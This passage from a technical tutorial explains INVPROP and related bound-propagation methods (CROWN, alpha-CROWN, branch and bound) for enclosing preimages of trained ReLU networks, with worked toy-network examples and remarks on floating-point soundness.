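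Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, tightened the bounds by removing weights or whole neurons from the network. This made their optimisation problems 10 to 10,000 times faster to solve, which they attribute both to narrower pre-activation bounds and to smaller programs with fewer on/off variables. Pruning is useful when the network can be freely chosen. It is less useful for a network already in use, because the pruned network computes a different function, and enclosing its preimage proves nothing about the original network's preimage.

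For a fixed network, the obvious way to get narrower bounds is to use the output condition, but it has to be applied jointly with the constraints from the layers before the neuron. Kotha and colleagues show this on the first neuron of the toy network. The constraints before its ReLU give a range of [−2, 2]. The constraints after it give only an upper limit of 1.02, because the ReLU maps every negative input to 0. Intersecting the two leaves [−2, 1.02]. Applying all the constraints jointly gives [0, 0.01], which is about 300 times narrower.

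### One linear program per bound is too slow

The linear program can tighten a neuron's bounds using all the constraints jointly. One keeps the constraints but replaces the objective cᵀx with the neuron's pre-activation, then minimises it to get a new lower bound l and maximises it to get a new upper bound u. Ehlers did this in 2017. He added the property under test to the linear program, minimised and maximised the value at every node, used the results to build tighter triangles and, where worthwhile, repeated the process. Using the output condition to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons therefore predates INVPROP, but the difficulty was the amount of computation required.

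Each round takes two linear programs per neuron, so the largest network in Kotha and colleagues' experiments, with 167,000 neurons, would need 334,000 of them. Each program is also larger than in forward verification, because it uses the output condition and so has to include the whole network, even to bound a neuron in the first layer. A forward verifier can leave out the layers after the neuron it is bounding. One round is rarely enough, because each new bound changes the triangles in all the other programs.

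*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes several options for these bounding problems, ranging from the linear relaxation to the full mixed-integer program. One intermediate option keeps the later layers but relaxes their ReLUs. The extra computation for the more exact options is hard to justify. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the effort of solving mixed-integer programs for the bounds quickly outweighs the time the bounds save later, and it uses only the linear relaxation.

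Even the linear version takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues solved it for every hidden neuron of their networks, in forward problems without an output condition. The programs within a layer are independent, so they could run them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Their experiments still took more than 22 CPU-years, and for one set of measurements they had to limit themselves to ten images from each dataset. Kotha and colleagues judged that solving the inverse version repeatedly for each neuron would take too much computation, and replaced each linear program with a dual bound that a graphics processor can compute for many neurons at once.

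## How INVPROP uses the output constraint

INVPROP gets its dual bounds by extending backward bound propagation, which forward verifiers already used. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN, and INVPROP keeps almost all of CROWN's method.

### Carrying a bound back to the input

To find a lower limit on a network's output over a box of inputs, CROWN starts from the output and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input is left.

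A linear layer only needs a substitution, Wv + b in place of z. At an unstable ReLU, CROWN has to replace the neuron's output a with a line in its pre-activation z, and the sign of a's coefficient decides which line is safe:

- If the coefficient is positive, a smaller a makes the total smaller, so CROWN uses a line that never lies above the ReLU: a ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
- If the coefficient is negative, a larger a makes the total smaller, so CROWN uses the upper edge of the triangle: a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

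Stable neurons need no approximation. The final result is a linear function of x that never exceeds the true output in the box. Minimizing this function requires no solver, because each coordinate takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

In the toy network, y = a₁ + a₂, and the pre-activations are x and x + 1. Both coefficients are positive, so

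y ≥ α₁x + α₂(x + 1) = (α₁ + α₂)x + α₂.

Over the domain [−2, 2] this is smallest at x = −2, where it equals −2α₁ − α₂. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one. Here that means α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.75, which gives y ≥ −1.75. CROWN can choose the lower slopes separately, and setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. On real networks, Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that choosing the slopes separately improved the proven limits by up to 26%. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

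*Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest lower line for an unstable ReLU, in the sense that no other valid line is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Which slope gives the best final bound depends on the rest of the network and on the quantity being bounded. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as free parameters and adjusts them by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. With the best slopes, its bound equals the minimum of the triangle linear program for the same intermediate bounds. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds, so its final bound can be tighter than that of a linear program whose triangles stay fixed.

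To get those intermediate bounds, the verifier applies the same procedure to each hidden neuron as if it were the output. This loses the output constraint, because a bound on a neuron in layer 3, for example, depends only on the input box and layers 1 to 3. For a direction c in the input space, the calculation involves no layers at all, because cᵀx is already a linear function of the input. Its minimum is at a corner of the input box. In the toy network, CROWN can prove only that x ≥ −2, which was given.

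### Adding the constraint with multipliers

INVPROP brings the later layers in by changing the function that it carries back. Let γ be a list of non-negative numbers, one for each row of H. Instead of cᵀx, INVPROP bounds

cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

from below over the whole domain X. The result is still a valid lower bound on m(c), the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage, for two reasons:

1. For every x in the preimage, Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 and γ ≥ 0, so the added term is at most 0 and the sum is at most cᵀx.
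2. X contains the preimage, so the minimum of the sum over X is at most its minimum over the preimage, which by step 1 is at most m(c).

This argument holds even if γ is chosen poorly, but a good γ makes the bound tighter. The added term can be positive at inputs that violate the constraint, which raises the function there and may raise its minimum. But the term is negative at inputs that strictly satisfy the constraint, so a γ that is too large lowers the minimum again.

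The toy network shows both effects. To find how small x can be when c = 1, we use the constraint 1 − y ≤ 0 and bound x + γ(1 − y) from below. Because y has a negative coefficient, the backward step uses the upper lines, which combine to give y ≤ 1.25x + 2.5. Substituting this gives the lower bound (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ.

| γ | Linear function of x | Proven lower limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | −2 |
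| 0.4 | 0.5x − 0.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −0.25x − 1.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −1.5x − 3 | −6 |

At γ = 0.8 the terms in x cancel and the limit is −1.2. For larger γ the minimum moves to x = 2, where the output is 5 and satisfies y ≥ 1 by a wide margin. All five limits are valid, but the last is looser than the limit obtained without the output constraint.

The largest possible x takes more care. Now c = −1, the useful constraint is y − 1.02 ≤ 0, and y has a positive coefficient, so the slopes α₁ and α₂ come into play. The linear function is

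(γ(α₁ + α₂) − 1)x + γ(α₂ − 1.02).

| α₁ and α₂ | γ | Linear function of x | Proven upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −x | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | x − 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Slopes of 0 were ideal for the forward problem, but here no positive γ helps, because those slopes only give y ≥ 0, which doesn't conflict with y ≤ 1.02. With slopes of 1, the bound is either exact or worse than the domain's own bound, depending on γ. So INVPROP has to tune the slopes and multipliers together, and separately for each bound.

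The best values give −1.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.01, the same interval the linear program gave. The calculation required only substitution and comparing endpoints.

### The bound in full

Kotha and colleagues state this procedure for any number of layers as Theorem 1. Their recursion assumes that H and d are part of the last layer, which means replacing that layer's weights W⁽ᴸ⁾ with HW⁽ᴸ⁾ and its biases b⁽ᴸ⁾ with Hb⁽ᴸ⁾ + d. The network then outputs Hf(x) + d, and the constraint is that every output is at most 0.

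The theorem separates numbers into positive and negative parts. For a number t, [t]₊ = max(0, t) and [t]₋ = −min(0, t), so [−3]₊ = 0 and [−3]₋ = 3. Both parts are non-negative, and t = [t]₊ − [t]₋.

The recursion starts at the last layer and works back to the first:

ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −γ

ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = (W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾)ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾, for i = L − 1 down to 1.

The neuron's state then determines how each entry of ν⁽ⁱ⁾ is computed from the corresponding entry of ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾. In the table, l, u and α are that neuron's bounds and slope.

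| State of the neuron | Bounds | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | l ≥ 0 | ν̂ |
| Always off | u ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | (u/(u − l))[ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋ |

These quantities are the coefficients from the backward procedure with their signs reversed, so the running function has coefficient −ν̂ on a neuron's output and −ν on its pre-activation. When ν̂ is positive, the output's coefficient is negative and the procedure uses the upper line; when ν̂ is negative, it uses the lower line with slope α.

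Once the recursion reaches the input, let r = c − (W⁽¹⁾)ᵀν⁽¹⁾, which is the coefficient of x, and let l⁽⁰⁾ and u⁽⁰⁾ be the lower and upper corners of the input box. Theorem 1 says that for every α between 0 and 1 and every γ ≥ 0, the minimum of the linear program is at least

g(α, γ) = [r]₊ᵀl⁽⁰⁾ − [r]₋ᵀu⁽⁰⁾ − Σᵢ (ν⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀb⁽ⁱ⁾ + Σ ul[ν̂]₊/(u − l).

The first two terms are the minimum over the box. The third collects the biases of all L layers, and the last collects the constants from the unstable neurons' upper lines. Since l is negative, every entry in that last sum is zero or negative. The denominators printed in the paper's theorem have the neuron and layer indices swapped. The bounds in u − l belong to the same neuron as those in the numerator.

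The toy network's lower limit is a convenient check. For the constraint 1 − y ≤ 0, the combined last layer has weights (−1, −1) and bias 1.

- With γ = 0.8, ν⁽²⁾ = −0.8 and ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (0.8, 0.8).
- Both neurons are unstable, with upper slopes 0.5 and 0.75, so ν⁽¹⁾ = (0.4, 0.6).
- Both first-layer weights are 1, so r = 1 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0, and the box terms vanish.
- The first-layer biases are 0 and 1, so the bias term is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2.
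- The constants from the upper lines are −0.8 and −0.6.

The total is 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2, as before.

Kotha and colleagues instead derive the formula from the dual of the linear program. They attach a multiplier to each inequality and minimize over the network's variables. The hidden layers' values are unbounded in this minimization, so a non-zero coefficient on any of them would make the minimum minus infinity. Requiring all these coefficients to be zero gives the recursion.

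The derivation also shows where α comes from. An unstable neuron has two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Weighting the first by 1 − α and the second by α and adding them gives a ≥ αz. The slope α therefore sets how weight is divided between two inequalities of the linear program, which is why a single line per neuron can match a program that uses both edges at once.

### Bounding the hidden neurons too

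Theorem 1 bounds directions in the input space, but how tight these bounds are depends on the intermediate bounds l and u. If l and u came only from forward propagation, they would not reflect the output constraint. Theorem 2 therefore bounds any weighted sum of the input coordinates and the hidden neurons' pre-activations.

The formula for g stays the same. The recursion changes only for neurons whose pre-activations appear in the objective. If a pre-activation has weight c, the recursion subtracts c from that neuron's ν in each of the three cases. Setting c = 1 for one neuron and all other weights to 0 gives a lower bound on its pre-activation. Setting c = −1 instead gives a lower bound on the negative of its pre-activation, and flipping the sign turns this into an upper bound on the pre-activation.

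The printed Theorem 2 has a sign error here. It adds c in the unstable case instead of subtracting it, which can produce invalid bounds. With the printed sign and γ = 0, the upper bound on the toy network's second neuron is 1, but that neuron's pre-activation is 3 at x = 2.

With the right sign, γ = 0.8 gives that neuron a lower bound of −0.2, and γ = 0.5 with slopes of 1 gives it an upper bound of 1.01. This range is about a third as wide as the [−1, 3] from forward propagation, even though the constraint that narrowed it applies to a later layer.

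If γ = 0, then ν is zero in every layer after the neuron being bounded. Only that neuron's own weight is propagated back to the input, so the method is identical to α-CROWN. Kotha and colleagues therefore describe INVPROP as a strict generalisation of α-CROWN. Since γ = 0 is always allowed, the best INVPROP bound can't be looser than the best α-CROWN bound that uses the same relaxations.

### Searching for the multipliers

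The toy network's best multipliers are easy to find by hand. For larger networks, INVPROP uses projected gradient ascent. It computes how g changes with each slope and multiplier, then moves them all a little in the direction that raises g. It then projects them back into their allowed ranges by resetting any negative γ to 0 and any α outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Deep learning libraries such as PyTorch can differentiate every operation in g automatically.

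Kotha and colleagues start every α at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025. In the toy problem of finding how small x can be, with the other constraint's multiplier held at 0, the first bound is −1.975. If each step adds a tenth of the slope of g, the bound rises to −1.275 after seven steps. The eighth step overshoots to γ = 0.825, where the bound is −1.3, and the ninth moves γ back to 0.425, where the bound is −1.575. Smaller steps near the end would let the bound settle closer to −1.2.

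Every intermediate bound is valid, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best one it has found. With a tenth of the computing time, the enclosure is larger but still valid.

Gradient ascent can also stall. In the problem of how large x can be, starting with α = 0 and γ = 0 would leave the limit at 2, because raising γ alone makes the bound worse and changing α alone has no effect while γ is 0. On a large network, INVPROP may therefore fall somewhat short of the linear program's minimum.

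The backward procedure suits a graphics processor because it is mostly matrix multiplication. The processor can store the coefficients for different neurons in separate rows of one matrix and propagate them backward together. Kotha and colleagues optimise the lower and upper bounds of all the neurons in a layer in parallel.

Memory can become the limit instead. Each bound has its own slopes and multipliers, so a network with 1,000 unstable neurons has 2,000 bounds with up to 1,000 slopes each, or up to two million slopes in all. A network with ten times as many unstable neurons could need a hundred times as many slopes. For bound propagation in general, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the computation over several graphics processors.

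### The same bound as a forward problem

For a fixed γ, the function cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d) is a neural network with one output. It runs x through f, weights the results by γ and H, and adds cᵀx through a skip connection, a link that carries the input past the hidden layers to the output. Finding a lower bound for this network over the domain is ordinary forward verification. When INVPROP bounds a hidden neuron instead, the skip connection starts at that neuron's layer.

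Kotha and colleagues show that this view gives the same bound as Theorem 1 for feed-forward ReLU networks, because both solve the dual of the same linear program. In practice, this means INVPROP does not need a new theorem for each architecture. Any tool that can bound a ReLU network with branches and skip connections can in principle bound this one, if it can also adjust γ.

A better forward verifier often gives a better enclosure, but not in the toy network. The exact minimum of x + γ(1 − y) over the domain is −2 + γ for γ up to 0.8 and 2 − 4γ after that, which is what the straight-line approximations already gave. Even a perfect forward verifier therefore couldn't raise the lower bound on x above −1.2, its value at γ = 0.8. The remaining gap comes from replacing a strict constraint with a weighted penalty, and closing it requires a narrower range of inputs.

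### Running it today

Kotha and colleagues published the code for their experiments, but in the INVPROP repository they advise against using that version for anything else and direct users to two maintained programs. One is auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for networks written in PyTorch. The other is α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier built on that library. (The β refers to similar multipliers, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), that enforce the case splits of branch and bound.)

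INVPROP was added to the auto_LiRPA library in March 2024, according to the project page of Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020). The current documentation still lists it among the supported algorithms, and the library includes a small example that encloses a preimage. The library requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. The setup instructions in the original repository use an environment file that appears to be for PyTorch 1.11, so the library's example is probably the better place to start.

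α,β-CROWN, the tool that contains INVPROP, is in active use. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. MathWorks offers a MATLAB interface to it. The tool is still usually used for forward verification, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes as proving F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. The paper adds that the tool can handle tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor.

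To enclose a preimage with α,β-CROWN, the user therefore adds a linear layer at the front of the network that copies the inputs and also computes cᵀx for each chosen direction c. For the thin diagonal strip in the previous section, one extra neuron would compute x₁ − x₂. The verifier then bounds this neuron like any other, and its lower and upper bounds define the two half-spaces that the box could not express. The user also chooses which layers' bounds should take the output constraint into account, which can save computation on large networks.

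The step sizes are also adjustable. By default, auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* use Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step for each parameter, and shrink the learning rate by 2% at a time. The learning rate for α starts at 0.5. The learning rate for γ has a separate setting, which is 0.01 in the INVPROP repository's example command.

### What rounding does to the proof

Theorems 1 and 2 are about real numbers, but computers store most real numbers only approximately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes rounding errors in the verifier's calculation from those in the network's calculation when someone uses it, either of which can break a guarantee.

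Even a tiny error in the verifier can make a bound false. The toy network's exact upper limit is x ≤ 0.01, but in single precision, a common format for neural networks, the nearest number to 0.01 is about 0.00999999978. A program that stores the limit in this format excludes x = 0.01, which belongs to the preimage. An error of two parts in a hundred million won't matter to a robot that keeps a few centimetres from the wall, but rounding errors can accumulate over many layers.

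Rounding errors can also be exploited deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an already trained network that violated the robustness claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They conclude that a reliable verifier has to model rounding accurately or allow for it conservatively.

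The conservative remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) does this, but only on ordinary processors, and users can switch it off for speed. PyTorch's standard operations round to the nearest number, which can make a lower bound too high or an upper bound too low. INVPROP may not need careful rounding throughout, because any α and γ within their ranges give a valid bound. The search for these multipliers could run in fast arithmetic, and a second program could then evaluate g once at the values found, rounding outward. The second program would also have to recompute every intermediate bound that g relies on, again rounding outward.

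None of this covers rounding in the network itself. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 but comes to 0 in double precision when evaluated from left to right and rounded down. The result of a long sum depends on the precision and the order of the additions, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines. An input just outside a correctly computed enclosure might then produce an output just inside the output set. The 2026 paper on floating-point execution reports counterexamples of this kind even against a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct. To cover the deployed network, an engineer would need a bound on its rounding error, and could then enlarge the output set by that amount before computing the preimage.

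## Why the bounds need several passes

INVPROP's formula takes the bounds l and u of the unstable neurons as given, so even the best slopes and multipliers only give the best answer for those bounds. Tighter bounds would shrink the triangles, which would tighten the bounds further. The verifier therefore has to decide in what order to compute the bounds.

In forward verification, each layer's bounds depend only on what comes before it, so a verifier can compute them in order from layer 1 to the output. A second pass would return the same bounds.

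With an output constraint, a bound in layer 3 also depends on the triangles in later layers, because the verifier propagates the constraint backward through them. Layer 3's bounds therefore depend on layer 4's, which in turn depend on layer 3's, so the verifier cannot finish either layer first. Kotha and colleagues conclude that it has to make repeated passes, each time using the latest values to tighten all the bounds.

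Using the current bounds to prove new ones is sound. The first bounds come from the whole domain, so they hold for every input in the preimage. If the current bounds hold for all of these inputs, then the inputs also satisfy the triangles built from them, and any new bound proved from the triangles holds too. The verifier can therefore stop after any pass and still have a valid over-approximation.

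However, the new bounds are only guaranteed to hold for inputs that lead to the output set. One pass on the toy network proves that the first neuron's pre-activation is at most 0.01 for those inputs, but at x = 1, which is outside that group, it is 1. A program can reuse the bounds for a subset of the original output set, but not for an unrelated output set.

### Algorithm 1

Kotha and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1:

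1. Compute cheap bounds for every neuron from the domain alone.
2. In the last hidden layer, tighten the lower and upper bounds of every neuron by gradient ascent on the formula from the previous section.
3. Do the same for the layer before it, and continue back to the input.
4. Tighten the half-spaces that enclose the preimage.
5. Return to step 2 if the half-spaces are still improving.

For step 1, they pass ranges forward through the network and then tighten them with reverse symbolic interval propagation, a backward method similar to CROWN. INVPROP would eventually improve crude ranges, but they found that tightening them first significantly reduced the total run time.

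The program tightens the half-spaces together with the bounds on the inputs. It checks for progress only every tenth iteration, after taking ten extra steps on the half-spaces to measure it more precisely. If progress has been small, the program stops or splits the domain.

### The toy network, pass by pass

The toy network has only one hidden layer, but its two neurons already depend on each other. The calculation below uses the best multipliers in each pass and takes all its bounds from the previous pass. (Algorithm 1 updates the neurons first and uses their new bounds for the input straight away, so its limits on x would be one pass ahead of these.)

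The first pass uses the triangles for the whole domain, which give −1.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.01, as before. The second neuron's pre-activation, x + 1, must then lie between −0.2 and 1.01.

In the second pass, both neurons are still unstable, and both of their intervals are 1.21 wide. The new upper edges are

a₁ ≤ 0.01(x + 1.2)/1.21

a₂ ≤ 1.01(x + 1.2)/1.21

and they add up to y ≤ 1.02(x + 1.2)/1.21. Since y must be at least 1, x + 1.2 must be at least 1.21/1.02, or about 1.1863. Hence x ≥ −0.0137.

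Much of this gain comes from the upper limit on x. If that limit had stayed at 2, the edges would have added up to y ≤ 5(x + 1.2)/3.2, and the second pass would have proved only that x ≥ −0.56. So tightening one side of an interval can help tighten the other.

In the third pass, x + 1 lies between 0.9863 and 1.01, so the second neuron is stable and a₂ = x + 1 exactly. Only the first neuron still has a triangle, and its upper edge is

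a₁ ≤ 0.01(x + 0.0137)/0.0237 ≈ 0.4215x + 0.0058.

This gives y ≤ 1.4215x + 1.0058. Since y must be at least 1, x is at least −0.0041.

| Passes completed | Proven bounds on x | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 400 |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] | 121 |
| 2 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | 2.37 |
| 3 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | 1.41 |
| 4 | [−0.0017, 0.01] | 1.17 |
| 5 | [−0.0008, 0.01] | 1.08 |

The upper limit is exact after one pass, but the lower limit never reaches its true value of 0. From the third pass on, each pass turns a lower limit of −t into

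−0.01t/(t + 0.02),

which is still negative. As long as the first neuron's lower bound is below 0, its triangle has some area, so it allows a₁ to be slightly positive where x is slightly negative. For small t, the formula gives about −t/2, so each pass roughly halves the remaining error. After ten passes, the lower limit is about −0.00002.

### Deciding when to stop

Optimisation researchers found the same behaviour in routines that narrow the ranges of variables. In *On feasibility based bounds tightening*, Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues (2012) describe a routine that minimises and maximises each variable over a relaxation, rebuilds the relaxation from the new ranges and repeats. The ranges may approach a limit without ever reaching it. For a faster routine that uses interval arithmetic, they show that the limit is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of ranges that another round would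 leave unchanged.

Bounds can take many passes to tighten, even for two equations as simple as x₂ = ax₁ and x₁ = ax₂, where a is greater than 1 and both variables lie between 0 and 1. The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 0. The faster routine, which handles one equation at a time, first proves that x₁ ≤ 1/a and then that x₂ ≤ 1/a². Each further round divides both limits by a². If a = 2, the ranges shrink fast. If a = 1.001, the first round lowers the limits by only about 0.1% and 0.2%, so a program that stops when progress falls below 1% would leave almost the whole square of possible values.

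For linear constraints, Belotti and colleagues can compute the limit of the faster routine with a single linear program instead of repeated rounds. Their method does not apply directly to INVPROP, because the slope of a triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l), is not linear in the bounds.

Belotti and colleagues also warn that a small improvement can come just before a large one. This happens in the toy network if its domain is [−100, 100]. The first pass raises the lower limit on x from −100 to −99.0, and the second raises it to −1.93. Someone who watched only the lower limit might stop after the first pass and miss that the upper limit had fallen from 100 to 0.01.

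### When another pass changes nothing

Passes can also stall far from the true preimage. Take two inputs, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 3, and suppose the output set requires

x₂ + |x₁| − x₁ ≥ 2

x₂ + |x₁| + x₁ ≥ 2.

A ReLU network can compute these outputs, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). If x₁ is positive or zero, then |x₁| − x₁ = 0 and the first constraint requires x₂ ≥ 2. If x₁ is negative, the second constraint requires the same. The preimage is therefore the region where x₂ is between 2 and 3, which is a third of the domain.

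Both ReLUs are unstable, and their upper edges are

ReLU(x₁) ≤ 0.5x₁ + 1

ReLU(−x₁) ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.

They add up to |x₁| ≤ 2 for every x₁. At x₁ = 0, the relaxation can therefore treat |x₁| as 2, and both constraints hold even with x₂ = 0. The first pass cannot raise the lower limit on x₂ above 0, so a box around the preimage is still the whole domain, with an approximation ratio of 3. Slanted half-spaces lower the ratio to 2, because substituting |x₁| ≤ 2 into the two constraints gives x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≥ −x₁.

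A second pass could improve the result only if the first had narrowed the bounds on x₁. But the points (−2, 2) and (2, 2) are both in the preimage, so the bounds [−2, 2] are already exact. The triangles stay the same, so every later pass gives the same result. Solving the linear program exactly wouldn't help either.

In the original toy example, the inputs that the relaxation wrongly allowed were at one end of the interval. Excluding them narrowed the neurons' bounds, which improved the next pass. Here the relaxation is loosest at x₁ = 0, in the middle of the interval, and the preimage has points on both sides. A single interval cannot exclude its middle, so branch and bound has to split the domain there.

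### Passing intervals in both directions

Using output information to tighten the bounds on earlier layers is an old idea. In the 1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which gives each neuron an interval that its output must lie in. A forward phase uses the intervals in one layer to tighten those in the next, and a backward phase does the reverse. Both phases solve linear programs. The method repeats the two phases across all the layers, and the intervals can only shrink or stay the same.

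Thrun wanted to prove rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the network chooses class C". To test a rule, he added the requirement that the network does not choose C and refined the intervals. A contradiction proved the rule by showing that the outputs outside class C had an empty preimage in the box.

He tried this on a network that modelled a robot arm, looking for joint positions that would keep the arm from hitting its table. One rule covered 17.1% of the possible positions. The regions near the border between safe and unsafe positions were much harder to cover, and 10,000 rules for both classes together covered only 84.4% of the space.

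Thrun identified two limits of the method: it needs many linear programs, and it analyses each layer of weights separately, which makes the intervals too cautious. His networks used smooth activation functions rather than ReLUs, but the same procedure on the toy network shows the second problem:

- Since a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.02 and neither output can be negative, a₂ ≤ 1.02. Hence x + 1 ≤ 1.02, so x ≤ 0.02.
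- Going forward again, a₁ is at most 0.02. Since a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1, a₂ is at least 0.98, so x ≥ −0.02.
- Going forward once more gives a₁ between 0 and 0.02 and a₂ between 0.98 and 1.02. These intervals are consistent with the output set, so nothing changes.

The result, [−0.02, 0.02], is four times as long as the preimage. It is much tighter than INVPROP's first pass, but the method can't improve on it. The intervals do not capture that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same x, so they allow a₁ = 0.02 together with a₂ = 0.98, even though a₂ is 1.02 when a₁ is 0.02. INVPROP accounts for this dependence by carrying linear functions back to the input, and its second pass already gives a tighter enclosure.

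Two more recent methods for controllers, ReBreach-LP and DRIP, also use output information indirectly. Kotha and colleagues explain that these methods use the output constraint to tighten the input bounds, then use those to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. This can lose information when the preimage lies at an angle to the axes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), must be at most 0. The preimage is the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each input can still take any value from −1 to 1, so the input box does not shrink and the neuron keeps its bounds of [−2, 2]. INVPROP bounds the neuron directly and proves that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so the neuron no longer needs a triangle relaxation.

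### What the passes gain and what they cost

Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of repeated passes on a network that represents ten time steps of a controlled robot. The total width of the bounds in the second hidden layer fell by about two orders of magnitude, and the approximation ratio fell by about four. Some of this improvement may come from the slopes and multipliers, which also improve as gradient ascent continues. The measurement doesn't separate their effect from that of the smaller triangles. It also covers only one problem with two inputs, so it doesn't show how much other networks would gain.

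The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Kotha and colleagues describe the cost as quadratic in the number of layers, compared with linear for a single sweep. The ten-step network has 21 layers. Each of its 20 hidden layers needs a backward calculation that starts at the output and crosses all 21 layers, and so do the half-spaces. One pass therefore takes 21 × 21 = 441 layer steps, and gradient ascent repeats them many times. Simple interval propagation takes 21. (A full CROWN sweep is also quadratic, but it takes only 231 steps because each calculation starts at the layer being bounded.)

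In the control problem, Kotha and colleagues avoid much of this work by reusing bounds. If a state leads to the obstacle in ten steps, the state after the first step leads there in nine. The bounds proved for the nine-step network therefore hold for the matching layers of the ten-step network, so the program tightens only the few new bounds.

Another remedy is to apply the output constraint only to layers near the output and leave the earlier layers with their looser bounds. Kotha and colleagues did this for YOLO, an object-detection network, applying the constraint to the last two hidden layers. With the number of constrained layers fixed at two, the extra computation grows only linearly with depth. These layers are also a sensible choice because few relaxed ReLUs separate them from the output constraint.

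Forward verifiers face a similar trade-off when they split a problem into many cases. Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing every layer's bounds for each case takes more time than the tighter bounds save, so existing programs usually compute the hidden neurons' bounds once and keep them. Clip-and-Verify updates these bounds with less computation. Bound propagation has already produced linear functions of the input that bound each neuron, and a linear inequality that any unsafe input must satisfy. Clip-and-Verify uses the inequality to shrink the input box, then evaluates those functions over the smaller box.

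The first step needs only simple arithmetic. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and the inequality is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0.5, setting x₂ to 0 shows that x₁ ≤ 0.5, and setting x₁ to 0 shows that x₂ ≤ 0.25. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the update can take 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds. The update is less thorough than recomputing because the stored functions for deeper layers still come from the old, wider triangles.

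Shrinking the box also fails on the slanted example, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 leaves both input ranges unchanged. Clip-and-Verify has a second method that applies the inequality directly to each neuron's stored function, which would prove that the neuron is off. With one inequality, the program finds the exact best value of a single multiplier by sorting the few values where the slope of the bound changes. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy. Still, when there are many unstable neurons, they apply the method only to those whose bounds they expect to matter most.

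## Branch and bound, and when verification is complete

The passes stalled on a preimage that was a box, so the whole gap came from relaxation error, meaning that the triangles allow outputs the network never produces. If a preimage is not convex, the passes can also leave a gap between it and its convex hull.

The absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has only the second gap. On the domain [−2, 2], INVPROP's first pass already returns [−1, 1], the convex hull of the preimage of the output 1, and no smaller interval contains that preimage.

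Kotha and colleagues reduce both gaps with branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into cases, called branches, and encloses the part of the preimage in each one. It discards branches that provably contain none of it and splits a branch again if its enclosure is still too loose.

### Splitting the inputs

Input splitting chooses a coordinate i and a value s, then cuts the domain into one branch where xᵢ ≤ s and another where xᵢ ≥ s. Each branch is a smaller box with its own intermediate bounds, slopes and multipliers, so the verifier can treat it as a new problem.

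Every input in the preimage lies in at least one branch, and that branch's enclosure contains it. The union of the enclosures therefore over-approximates the whole preimage, and it doesn't have to be convex. For the absolute-value network, a cut at x = 0 gives the enclosures {−1} on the left and {1} on the right, and their union is exactly the preimage.

The same cut finishes the first toy example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) with y between 1 and 1.02:

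- For x between 0 and 2, both neurons are on, so y = 2x + 1 and the enclosure is [0, 0.01].
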